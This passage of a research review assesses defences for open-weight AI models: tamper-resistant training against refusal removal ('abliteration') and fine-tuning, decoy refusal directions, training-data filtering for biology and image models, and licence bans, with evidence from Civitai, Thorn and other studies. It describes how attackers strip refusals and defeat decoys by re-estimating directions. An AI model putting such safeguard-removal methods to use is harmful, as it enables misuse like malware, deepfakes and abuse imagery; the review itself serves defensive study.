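SEAM offered hardly any protection. TAR did better, but it had made the model much less capable, cutting its general knowledge score from 68% to 47%. A second simple method, which did not change the model's weights, had much less effect on either defence.

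The success rates after abliteration are higher than someone modifying a model would get from a single altered version, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 different edits and counted a request as successful if any edited version answered it. When they chose a single edit in advance, requests to the SEAM model still succeeded 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, compared with 6% and 30% for TAR. On HarmBench, TAR had the higher rate, at 40% compared with 8% for SEAM.

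It is unclear how well TAR resists abliteration, because the paper's results conflict. One table gives 33% for TAR on HarmBench, and another gives 77% for what should be the same search. In a later experiment with the same parent model and BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% earlier.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence that simulates abliteration during training. By itself, it cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it cut the success rate of abliteration to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 77% to 43%. These are the paper's best combined results, but a modified model would still answer a large share of harmful requests.

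### Giving the attacker a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization is the clearest recent success, at least in tests by its inventors, Muhamed and colleagues. Abliteration finds the refusal direction by comparing the model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless requests. The defence repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When the model recognises a harmful request, these neurons produce a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction. This decoy signal dominates the attacker's comparison, so the attacker removes it and leaves the refusal mechanism in place.

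The inventors prove a limit on how much of the refusal mechanism the attacker can hit. In simplified symbols:

overlap ≤ r / (d − n)

Here d is the strength of the decoy in the attacker's comparison, n is the strength of everything else in it, and r is the part of n that carries the real refusal signal. An overlap of 0 means the attacker misses refusal completely, and 1 means the direction he removes belongs to it. With made-up values of 10 for d, 2 for n and 1 for r, the overlap is at most 0.125. This limit holds only if d is larger than n and the decoys are separate from refusal. It applies to one fixed comparison, so it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who makes a new comparison after each edit.

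The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoy cut the success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1% to 1.8%. Across six model families, the average success rate stayed below 10%. An automated removal program reached 18% in the best of 200 attempts, down from 88.7%. But when an attacker repeated the comparison over as many as eight rounds, the success rate reached 65%, higher than the 58% allowed by the best older defence in the same test.

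Each attempt at adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one data-centre chip, and the model lost little ability. Some older defences need hours of training and transfer poorly between models. Circuit breakers, for instance, held standard abliteration to 1.1% on Llama 3 but 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. The comparison may make the decoy look better than it is, because Muhamed and colleagues tried about 30 settings for their own method and only three to five for each rival defence on the additional models.

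They also left out two things that a real modifier could do: fine-tune the model, or start from a copy from before the decoy was added. Fine-tuning defeated nearly everything that Hossain and colleagues tested. A developer could keep modifiers from getting an earlier copy by releasing only the hardened version, but it would have to withhold the pretrained checkpoint too. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could harden models that other people upload, but a modifier can still use the original if it is available elsewhere.

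*Bait-and-Recover*, also from September 2026, has a similar gap. It tests its defence only against automated searches for a successful edit and doesn't compare it directly with earlier defences. No outside group appears to have tested either defence against fine-tuning, or against attackers who design a new method with the decoys in mind. TAR's history is a good reason to wait for such tests before relying on the inventors' figures.

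### The attacker moves last

Once a model is public, its defence has to withstand tampering methods that nobody has invented yet, because someone who wants to modify the model needs only one method that works and can wait for it.

If a defence has a 90% chance of withstanding any one method, and attackers eventually try 20 unrelated methods, its chance of surviving them all is about 12% (0.9^20). Real methods overlap, so this invented example somewhat overstates the problem, but each added method can only lower the chance. Young found a small example in Gemma-4-31B, whose refusals survived one kind of edit but not a newer one.

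Qi and colleagues suggest that inventors of these defences should make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Safe ratings are a useful model for test standards, but a similar rating would mean less protection for an open AI model. A burglar has to open every safe separately, whereas someone who gets past a model's defence can upload the modified version for everyone.

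### Can a higher cost still help?

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. Qi and colleagues accept that even the defences they broke may make tampering harder in some cases. Muhamed and colleagues argue that the main threat comes from people who run free removal programs without understanding them. A decoy that defeats those programs would stop such people, even if an expert could still remove the safeguard.

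The cost a defence adds is hard to estimate. In one study, data filtering, the sturdier alternative to training after pretraining, withstood up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on models with about 7 billion parameters. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about biological risks, roughly estimates the cost of that many steps at $200. At that rate, 2 cents a step, a defence that withstands 500 steps adds about $10. Even if a modifier needed 40 attempts, as in Hossain and colleagues' searches, the total would be $400, or 4 cents each if split among 10,000 users.

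Larger models would cost more to attack, but the post's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. Any such defence also has an upper limit, since nobody would pay more to break it than to train an equally good model without safeguards.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. The author considers two rates: costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year from cheaper computing alone, or 4.2 with better training methods included. For an attack to still cost more than $10,000 in three years, it would need to cost about $27,000 today at the slower rate and more than $700,000 at the faster one. AI agents that can do the engineering would also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

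The argument from skill is stronger than the argument from money, but it holds only if no skilled person shares an altered version. Someone probably will share one if the model is prominent, as happened within days with GLM-5.3. A decoy might work better for obscure models that no expert bothers to attack. It might also delay the first good uncensored version of a popular model, so offenders would have to use something else in the meantime.

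### Has anyone released a model with it?

The hardened models in these tests were research versions. Hossain and colleagues used five published by the defences' inventors and made the rest themselves. Kuo and colleagues trained their own, and Muhamed and colleagues added decoys to copies of existing models. None of the three groups names a widely used open model that its developer released with tamper-resistant training.

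Young's results give a little indirect evidence about recent releases. After the best edits, all five of the newer models he tested refused 18% or less of the harmful requests. If any of their developers had added tamper-resistant training without announcing it, that training did not work well against the edits he used.

Developers have had reasons not to use tamper-resistant training. Clare and colleagues judged in November 2025 that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". TAR would have removed much of a model's ability, a serious drawback when people compare models by their scores. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) says that public disclosures did not suggest that developers of open models were thoroughly testing what those models could do with the safeguards removed. Developers who don't measure that risk have little reason to reduce it.

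Defences that do little harm to a model's quality, such as decoys, weaken the objection about quality, but a developer acting alone would still gain little. People who modify models could switch to a rival's unprotected one, and the post on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that even if someone invents a good safeguard, nothing obliges developers around the world to adopt it.

The effect on modifiers' choices is therefore untested. A fair test would need a popular model with a working defence and an undefended rival of similar ability, size and licence. Researchers could compare how soon a good uncensored version of each appeared, how many people managed to make one, and which versions application builders used. The number of uncensored versions alone could mislead, because a defence that stopped 99 of 100 modifiers would make the hardened model look unpopular on a hub even if the remaining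 modifier's upload supplied everyone who wanted it.

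## Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning harmful material, so that people who modify the model can't recover it. For specialist scientific knowledge, filtering has withstood tampering far better than safeguards added after pretraining. It is less useful against fraud or harassment, which require little special knowledge. The best evidence on how people who modify models respond to filtering comes from image models. People made about one two-hundredth as many sexual derivatives of a filtered generation of Stable Diffusion as of the generation before it. But they also made far fewer ordinary derivatives, and it is unclear how much of the filtered generation's unpopularity was due to the filter.

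### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so someone can remove the refusals without understanding the forbidden subject. The same edit works for malware and poisons.

If developers filtered a subject out of the training data, someone who removes the model's refusals gets a model that readily answers questions on that subject but answers them badly. To fix that, that person has to find the missing material, which may take the expertise to tell good sources from bad ones. They then have to train the model on it for much longer than it takes to undo refusal training, and check that the answers are correct.

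Unlike refusal training, filtering also covers the pretrained checkpoint, which lacks the harmful knowledge just as the finished model does.

The drawback is that developers have to decide what to filter before pretraining and can't add a filter to a finished model. They also have to be able to separate the harmful material from everything else. This is easier for technical papers on dangerous viruses, which are a small and recognisable part of the web, than for scams, because a convincing scam email draws on the same knowledge as any polite letter from a bank.

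### A test with biology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of filtering for language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data for some of them. All the models trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

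The filter had two stages. The researchers used a language model to list telltale terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Any training document with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether to remove it based on its content. For most of the training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. In the final phase, they filtered one model's data with the list alone, which removed 9.4% of the documents, and another's with both stages, which removed 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

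O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with the kind of multiple-choice biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. These questions are easier to guess than they look, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, without the other options shown. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

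The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. They used up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any comparable study that they found. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breakers, one of these defences, but made no difference to the filtered models.

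O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. A modifier who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The Effective Altruism Forum post discussed earlier supports this, with an estimate of about $200 for this much computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be the main obstacle. They used a ready-made collection, whose creators spent more than $200,000 producing it, similar collections and the test questions. Someone assembling truly dangerous material would also need rarer expertise.

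Even a cost like that falls for each person if people share the result. $200,000 split among 10,000 users is $20 each, compared with 44 cents for removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. A fraudster might well pay $20. But few people want a model for biological weapons, and whoever had the expertise to repair one might not want to publish it. Filtering should therefore work best where the missing knowledge is specialised and there are few potential users.

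The experiment was limited to models that were weaker than other open models of their size and had never been trained to hold a conversation. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones, but nobody has tested this at that scale. The results also show only how well the filter held up against the attacks the researchers tried.

### What the filter did not stop

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

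This matters less for a lone offender than for an AI agent that searches the web by itself, because the offender has to find the passage first and can then read it himself. Even with an agent, the model would be helping with information that was already public.

Filtering also works poorly against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Two other research groups removed toxic and harmful text from their training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model needs some examples of harmful requests to learn to recognise them. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as insulting people or trying to comply with any request, but not to precise facts that appear in only a few documents.

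*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., October 2025) tested how well this kind of training works after someone removes a model's refusals. The study used several versions of SmolLM2, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, that one of those two groups had trained on differently prepared data. One version learned only from text that a classifier had rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material, from labels that marked harmful passages, or from examples of refusals.

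The researchers sent each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after blocking its refusal direction. The version with filtering alone lost refusals, as did the version with filtering and rewritten text, which had refused more harmful requests than any other version before the block. Versions that also had labels or examples of refusals kept more of their refusals, and the version with everything combined lost the fewest.

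These results are encouraging for developers who combine several measures, but the test was mild. The same edit had no effect on a Qwen3 model, whereas Young's best edits removed most of the refusals from all four of his Qwen models, so the edit was probably weaker than what someone determined to modify a model would use. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models from the same group, and the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt.

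Agnihotri and colleagues counted refusals but did not check whether the answers were useful. If a filtered model agreed to explain something it had never learned, they would count that as a failure even if the explanation was worthless. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the main benefit that filtering is supposed to have.

Most criminal services offer phishing emails, simple malware and erotic role-play, and developers may have no suitable material to filter out to prevent these uses. A developer could leave hacking tutorials out of the training data, but the code that encrypts a victim's files is much like the code that encrypts a backup. Removing all such code would make the model a poor programming assistant, and programmers are among the users the developer most wants.

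Several leading developers have said that they filter their pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. So nobody can yet compare how many uncensored derivatives a language model has with how well its training data was filtered. Image models allow something closer to that comparison.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

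Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight image generators from the British company Stability AI and its partners. The 1.x models, released between August and October 2022, were trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images that contained a lot of pornography and, as a researcher found in 2023, some child sexual abuse material. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the data. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to training on some sexual content for Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, though XL's technical report doesn't give the amount.

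Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted the derivatives of each generation on Civitai. Many of these are small add-on files that adjust the parent model, for example to draw in a certain style. They reported how many derivatives had a sexual tag and the ratio of those to ordinary ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of ordinary derivatives, which they did not report.

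| Generation | Sexual material in the training data | Sexual derivatives | Ratio to ordinary derivatives | Ordinary derivatives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| XL | Apparently less filtered than for 2.x | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Sexual derivatives fell from 37,075 to 186, but ordinary derivatives also fell, from about 75,700 to about 930. The drop in sexual derivatives alone therefore does not show that filtering worked.

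sexual derivatives: 37,075 ÷ 186 ≈ 199

ordinary derivatives: 75,700 ÷ 930 ≈ 81

fall specific to sexual use: 199 ÷ 81 ≈ 2.4

Version 2.x therefore had about 81 times fewer ordinary derivatives, and its derivatives were also about 2.4 times less likely to be sexual. If the ratio had stayed at 0.49, people would have made about 456 sexual derivatives of 2.x instead of 186, a difference of 270 on a site with tens of thousands of derivatives.

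The over-representation ratio shows the same pattern. Among the three generations, 2.x has 0.3% of the sexual derivatives and 0.9% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of about 0.4. The ratio is 0.9 for 1.x and 1.3 for XL. People made sexual versions of 2.x, the filtered generation, less often than its popularity would predict, and made them more often again with XL, when the filtering apparently loosened.

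A factor of 2.4 is not very large, though. XL's ratio is 1.4 times that of 1.x, and nobody has reported that XL's training data contained more sexual material. Some of the variation must come from other things, such as changes in what Civitai's users wanted between 2022 and 2025.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai for sexual images using three search terms. They found at least 179,345 images made with 1.x, at least 300,000 made with XL and only 128 made with 2.x. The count fell at least 1,400-fold from 1.x to 2.x, much more steeply than the number of derivatives. But the researchers give no count of ordinary images, so we can't separate the specific effect from the general one. Some images may also have turned up under more than one search term.

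### Did the filter make version 2 unpopular?

The filter caused the whole 199-fold fall if it was the reason people abandoned 2.x altogether, but at most a 2.4-fold fall if they abandoned it for unrelated reasons. The true figure could be anywhere in between.

Some users blamed the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit comment saying that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". The people who make sexual derivatives may also make many of the ordinary ones, along with guides and tools that others rely on, so if they stayed with 1.x, other users had a reason to stay too.

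The filter also removed more than pornography. When Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, it said that the filter for 2.0 had sharply reduced the number of people in the training images. This had made the model worse at drawing people, a problem for almost all users, so the company said it had loosened the filter. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found similar damage from a different filter in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed images of children from the training data of several models, and the models then had trouble drawing playgrounds. The models also had trouble drawing young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother".

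But Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's request, so instructions that had worked well with 1.x often gave different results. Another Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues complained that 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists as well as sexual content. A nudity filter wouldn't remove most portraits of celebrities or most paintings. The poorer depictions of celebrities could account for part of the factor of 2.4, since many people who make sexual derivatives want to depict someone famous.

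Timing is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because version 1.5 was only a month old when 2.0 came out and had little time to build a following. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) notes that Civitai opened in November 2022, the same month 2.0 was released. People must therefore have uploaded nearly all the 1.x derivatives there when they could have used 2.x instead. They chose 1.x about 80 times as often for ordinary purposes and about 200 times as often for sexual ones.

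Kamachee and colleagues call the link between filtering and reduced sexual use a "strong association", but accept that changes to the model's design or to the community's preferences may have contributed, which seems right. This is still the clearest case of modifiers turning away from a model after its developer made a choice about safety. However, almost nobody built on the model for any purpose, an outcome few companies would willingly accept.

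The filter did not make sexual images impossible. Creţu and colleagues cite later research that still produced explicit images with 2.x. People modifying 2.x could also have trained it on pornography, which is easy to obtain. Few did, probably in large part because 1.x was available for free.

### Offenders against children stayed with version 1.5

Civitai's figures mostly cover legal adult content. For child sexual abuse material, the best evidence on which model offenders choose comes from Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. In 2024, Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular parent model among offenders in dark-web communities dedicated to child abuse. The model was two years old by then, and its successors, 2.x and XL, had both been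 available for more than a year.

Thorn attributes the particular risk of Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly to its training data, which included abuse material, adult pornography and innocent pictures of children. A model that has learned two things separately can often combine them, so child-safety groups advise developers not to train one model on both pornography and pictures of children, even if they have removed all abuse material.

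The finding is consistent with offenders preferring unfiltered models, but it doesn't prove that they do. Hobbyists also preferred 1.5 to 2.x, and offenders mostly used derivatives that hobbyists had already trained further on adult pornography. Offenders may have chosen 1.5 because the larger community used it and it had the most derivatives.

Thorn doubts that better filtering of 1.5 would have changed much unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had been equally careful. The history of 2.x is somewhat more encouraging, because hobbyists could have added pornography to that model and hardly any did. But they could use 1.5 instead. If Stability AI and its partners had filtered every version from the start, many more people would have had a reason to put the missing material back.

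Thorn's account is now two years old, and offenders may have moved to newer models since. Version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in the late summer of 2024, apparently because the company that uploaded it took it down, but it stayed available elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, identified more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. These counts can't show which models offenders used, and they also depend on how hard analysts look.

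### Filtering out pictures of children

A developer that wants to sell an image generator for adult content could leave pictures of children out of the training data instead of leaving out pornography. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow child-safety guidelines that recommend keeping pictures of children separate from pornography. Creţu and colleagues were the first to assess whether removing pictures of children from the data achieves its purpose.

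Researchers first tested more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children in a large collection. The best one found 94% of them. If a developer had a billion images and 5% showed children, that method would miss 3 million of the 50 million pictures of children.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not try to produce abuse material. They used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, to test whether a model could still combine a concept targeted by the filter with another one. The filter made this harder but did not prevent it. Someone using the model as released needed at most 12 attempts to succeed with high probability. Further training on pictures of children removed almost all of the filter's remaining benefit, and would work even against a perfect filter.

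They conclude that such filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. This finding concerns what people can do if they try, whereas the Stable Diffusion counts reflect what people did. A filter that fails completely in the laboratory can still deter people who have an easier option. The experiment also removed images of children from the training data but not sexual content, because the researchers considered "sexually explicit conduct" too hard to define for a reliable filter. It therefore doesn't directly test Stability AI's approach with 2.x.

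In the biology experiment, the filter's effect withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but filtering gave the image model no lasting protection. The reason is probably the difference in what a modifier has to put back. Expert biology consists of thousands of separate facts, from sources that are hard to collect and judge, whereas the appearance of a child or a naked adult is a single visual idea, and suitable pictures are widely available.

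### Flux and the faces of real people

Deepfakes of real people are even harder to prevent by filtering. No developer's training data includes pictures of every private individual, so a model usually can't depict a chosen person until someone trains it on that person's face. Modifiers can now do this on a home computer with a few photographs.

Hawkins and colleagues studied who does this and with which models. On Civitai they found 34,439 derivatives that uploaders had tagged as depicting celebrities, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released the image model Flux. The researchers labelled 15,349 derivatives of Flux and Stable Diffusion by hand, using their names and descriptions.

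| | Flux | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Made to depict a real person | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7.3%) |
| Openly sexual, judging by the name | 208 (4.8%) | 411 (3.7%) |
| Downloads from Civitai of those depicting real people | 721,705 | 759,049 |

By this count, Flux accounts for 61% of the deepfake derivatives but only 23% of the others, an over-representation ratio of 2.6. The ratio for Stable Diffusion is 0.5. Deepfakes were also a growing share of new Flux add-ons on Civitai, making up 44.3% in December 2024.

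The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two families. Deepfakes are much more common on Civitai than on Hugging Face, and a larger share of the Flux derivatives came from Civitai. On Civitai alone, deepfakes make up 35% of Flux derivatives and 11% of Stable Diffusion derivatives, a ratio of about three instead of four. Flux was also only a few months old at the time, while the Stable Diffusion sample went back to 2022, and making deepfakes was becoming more popular in general.

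Hawkins and colleagues did not compare the training data of Flux and Stable Diffusion, so their figures are not a test of filtering. They attribute Flux's popularity to better image quality and cheaper customisation. The two models differ only slightly in how many of their derivatives are openly sexual, but that figure is unreliable because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to choose innocent names. In the whole sample, 96% of the deepfake derivatives depict women.

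Filtering nudity out of the training data could still help, because someone who has fine-tuned the model on a person's face then can't easily generate nude images of that person. Hawkins and colleagues consider more filtering of sexual material worthwhile but expect only limited benefits, because fine-tuning is so effective. A modifier would need one add-on for the face and another for the body, and thousands of other people have an interest in making the one for the body. The work of restoring general sexual content is therefore shared, as it is for removing refusals, and only the face add-on has to be made for the specific person.

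### Ten video models

What happened with image generators in 2022 is now happening with video generators. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular open-weight model families in late 2025. They searched for each model's name in three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For some models, they also counted videos on Civitai. For each source, they calculated how over-represented each model was in sexual content. They used sexual content in general as a stand-in for deepfake abuse, which they could not legally or ethically search for.

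| Model | What the developer reported about filtering sexual data | Reddit | Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence saying that it did | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Nothing | 1.90 | 0.89 | – |
| HunyuanVideo | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | Nothing | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| CogVideoX | An unspecified filter, mentioned in an email | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
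| Stable Virtual Camera | Nothing | 0.46 | – | – |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | Nothing | 0.30 | 0.71 | – |
| SeedVR2 | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.82 | – |
| Cosmos | Nothing | 0.01 | 0.83 | – |
| Mochi 1 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

Reported filtering did not always go with less use for sexual content. Of the two models whose developers reported it, CogVideoX has low ratios, but Wan, from Alibaba, is above 1 on every measure. Alibaba wrote that it had filtered inappropriate content from all its training data, but gave no details and did not answer the researchers' questions. People outside the company can't tell whether the filter was weak or whether it worked until people trained the model further.

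By contrast, the American startup Genmo reported no filtering or other safeguards for its model Mochi 1, and the model's licence doesn't mention intimate images made without consent. Yet Mochi 1 accounted for only 0.2% of the sexual results on Reddit and 0.7% of those on Civitai and the archive. Genmo may have filtered its data without reporting it, but it's at least as likely that people who make sexual videos found other models better or easier to run.

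The ratios are rough. For some models they differ greatly between sites. LTX-Video, for example, is at 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 on Civitai. Some model names are also everyday words. A search for "cosmos" in an AI art forum will find pictures of galaxies, and "mochi" is a Japanese rice cake. False matches in the ordinary results would make a model look less involved in sexual content than it is.

The paper also gives two sets of Reddit figures. The ratios are 2.54 for Wan and 1.90 for Stable Video Diffusion in the main results, but 1.39 and 1.04 in a footnote about Grok Imagine, a closed video generator that xAI deliberately allows to produce sexual content. Including Grok in the comparison can't explain the lower ratios, because by the footnote's numbers it should have raised the other models' ratios by about 12%. In both sets, Wan's ratio is above 1 and higher than Stable Video Diffusion's.

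Wan's over-representation nearly disappears in the count of finished videos on Civitai, where it accounts for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones. Its overall popularity on the site is enough to predict its share of the sexual videos almost exactly, without considering Alibaba's filter.

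## Licence terms

Licence terms have little visible effect on which models criminals use, because criminals can ignore them and developers can rarely enforce them. They do affect what some researchers and hosting companies will publish, which could reduce the supply of uncensored derivatives. In the best-documented case, though, other people had already uploaded equivalents.

### What the licences allow

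A licence sets the conditions on which a developer lets other people use, alter and share a model.

| Kind | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, MIT | Almost any use, including commercial use, as long as people who share the model keep the licence and notices |
| Community licence with use bans | Llama's licences, Google's terms for Gemma before Gemma 4 | Most commercial use, but not a list of forbidden uses such as making malware |
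| Non-commercial or research-only | Mistral AI Research License, some Creative Commons licences | No commercial use |

A developer can also gate a model, requiring people to accept the terms before downloading it. *Residual Paving* (2026), a study of selective changes to refusals, notes that Google does this with Gemma 3 on Hugging Face.

Some use policies forbid removing a model's refusals. Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids intentional action to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who uncensors Llama 4 therefore probably breaches the policy even if they never ask the model for anything harmful. Meta has a nearly identical clause for its Chameleon model, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to get round safety filters.

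Most popular models have no such ban. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found permissive licences on 61.4% and a use policy on 21.2%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* had found downloads shifting towards licences with use policies, but Google has since moved the other way, announcing the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 in *Gemma 4* (2026).

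### Why developers can rarely enforce a ban

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the older models, allow Google to restrict a user's access, "remotely or otherwise", if it reasonably believes the user is breaking the rules. Google may also end the agreement, after which the user must delete every copy. But Google can't see a copy running on someone's own computer or check that they have deleted it.

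Licence terms also face legal obstacles. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without clear notice or consent. Gating helps because everyone who downloads the model from the official page has to accept the terms, but someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy may never see them.

It is also unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, since copyright requires a human author. If it doesn't, a developer would have a weaker case against someone who never agreed to the terms.

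A use policy published alongside a permissive licence is weaker still. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and does not allow bans on particular uses, and a licence with such bans would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy, but most of its Qwen models are under Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues found no reference to the policy in the models' descriptions or licences.

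In the best-known breach, according to a Reuters report from November 2024, researchers linked to China's military used an early Llama model to build a tool for military purposes. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. Meta could identify them, but it could not take the weights back, and a Californian company has little hope of enforcing a licence against a Chinese military institute. No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals.

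### Do bans steer misuse?

Lin and colleagues checked the licences of the 98 uncensored models behind the 52 web applications they studied. They found that 25 of the models were restricted to non-commercial or research use, and that 25 of the applications used at least one of these models in breach of its terms. The count of applications may be slightly too high, because about 29% of the 52 were free to use, and a free service doesn't clearly break a ban on commercial use.

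The count also leaves out breaches of licences' bans on particular uses, because Lin and colleagues checked only whether each licence allowed commercial use. Nineteen of the applications used uncensored models under Llama's, Gemma's or similar terms, and any that offered malicious code would probably be breaking those terms.

Models with non-commercial licences are more common behind these applications than elsewhere, although they should be rarer if such terms put builders off. They make up about 26% of the uncensored models and about 12% of the censored open models that the applications used. On Hugging Face as a whole, they make up about 3% of models with a declared licence, according to figures in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025).

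The 3% covers models of every kind, and Lin and colleagues' category is slightly broader because it includes research licences. Hobbyists who make role-play models may also favour non-commercial terms. So the figures don't show that builders look for models with such terms, but the terms clearly did not stop builders from using those models.

The hub records show no deterrent effect either. Llama's licence bans certain uses, yet Llama was the most common architecture among the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found. Relative to its popularity, it also has more uncensored derivatives than Qwen, which is mostly under permissive licences. If the bans deterred people from modifying models, Llama should have had relatively fewer.

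Comparisons between model families can't isolate the effect of the licence, though. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers often filter training data and train models to refuse in line with their use policies, so a family with a strict policy may also have stricter refusals. Licences can also matter indirectly. If Llama 2's fairly generous commercial terms helped make it popular, as Lin and colleagues suggest, they also helped make it a common base for uncensored derivatives.

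Kamachee and colleagues recorded whether the licences of ten video models mention intimate images made without consent. Five forbid them and the other five don't mention them. Stability AI's licences for Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera have the longest bans, at two sections each. The other three bans are each a sentence or one or two bullet points long.

The table groups the models and gives each group's over-representation ratio for sexual content. Wan has its own row because it would otherwise hide the results for the other models without a ban.

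| Does the licence forbid non-consensual intimate images? | Models | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio on Civitai and archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos | 1.04 | 0.73 (without Stable Virtual Camera) |
| Not mentioned | Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Not mentioned | Mochi 1, LTX-Video, CogVideoX, SeedVR2 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

On both measures, the ratios for the models in the first row fall between Wan's and those of the other four models. If the bans worked, the first-row models should have the lowest ratios. Stable Video Diffusion, which has one of the longest bans, has a ratio of 1.90 on Reddit, though 0.89 on Civitai and the archive. Mochi 1 has no ban, and its ratio is 0.05 on both measures.

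Ten models are too few to rule out a small effect, especially as Stable Video Diffusion accounts for more than three-quarters of the first group's sexual results on Reddit. The searches also covered lawful sexual content, so a high ratio doesn't prove that people were breaking the licence.

Image models give little reason to expect that banning misuse in a licence will prevent it. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a licence and a user agreement, but its 1.x models still became the main tools for making intimate images of people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model.

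### How the terms get lost

Even people who would respect a ban may never learn of it, because the terms often disappear as others alter and reuse a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. The licence changed in about 15% of them, mostly from stricter to looser terms.

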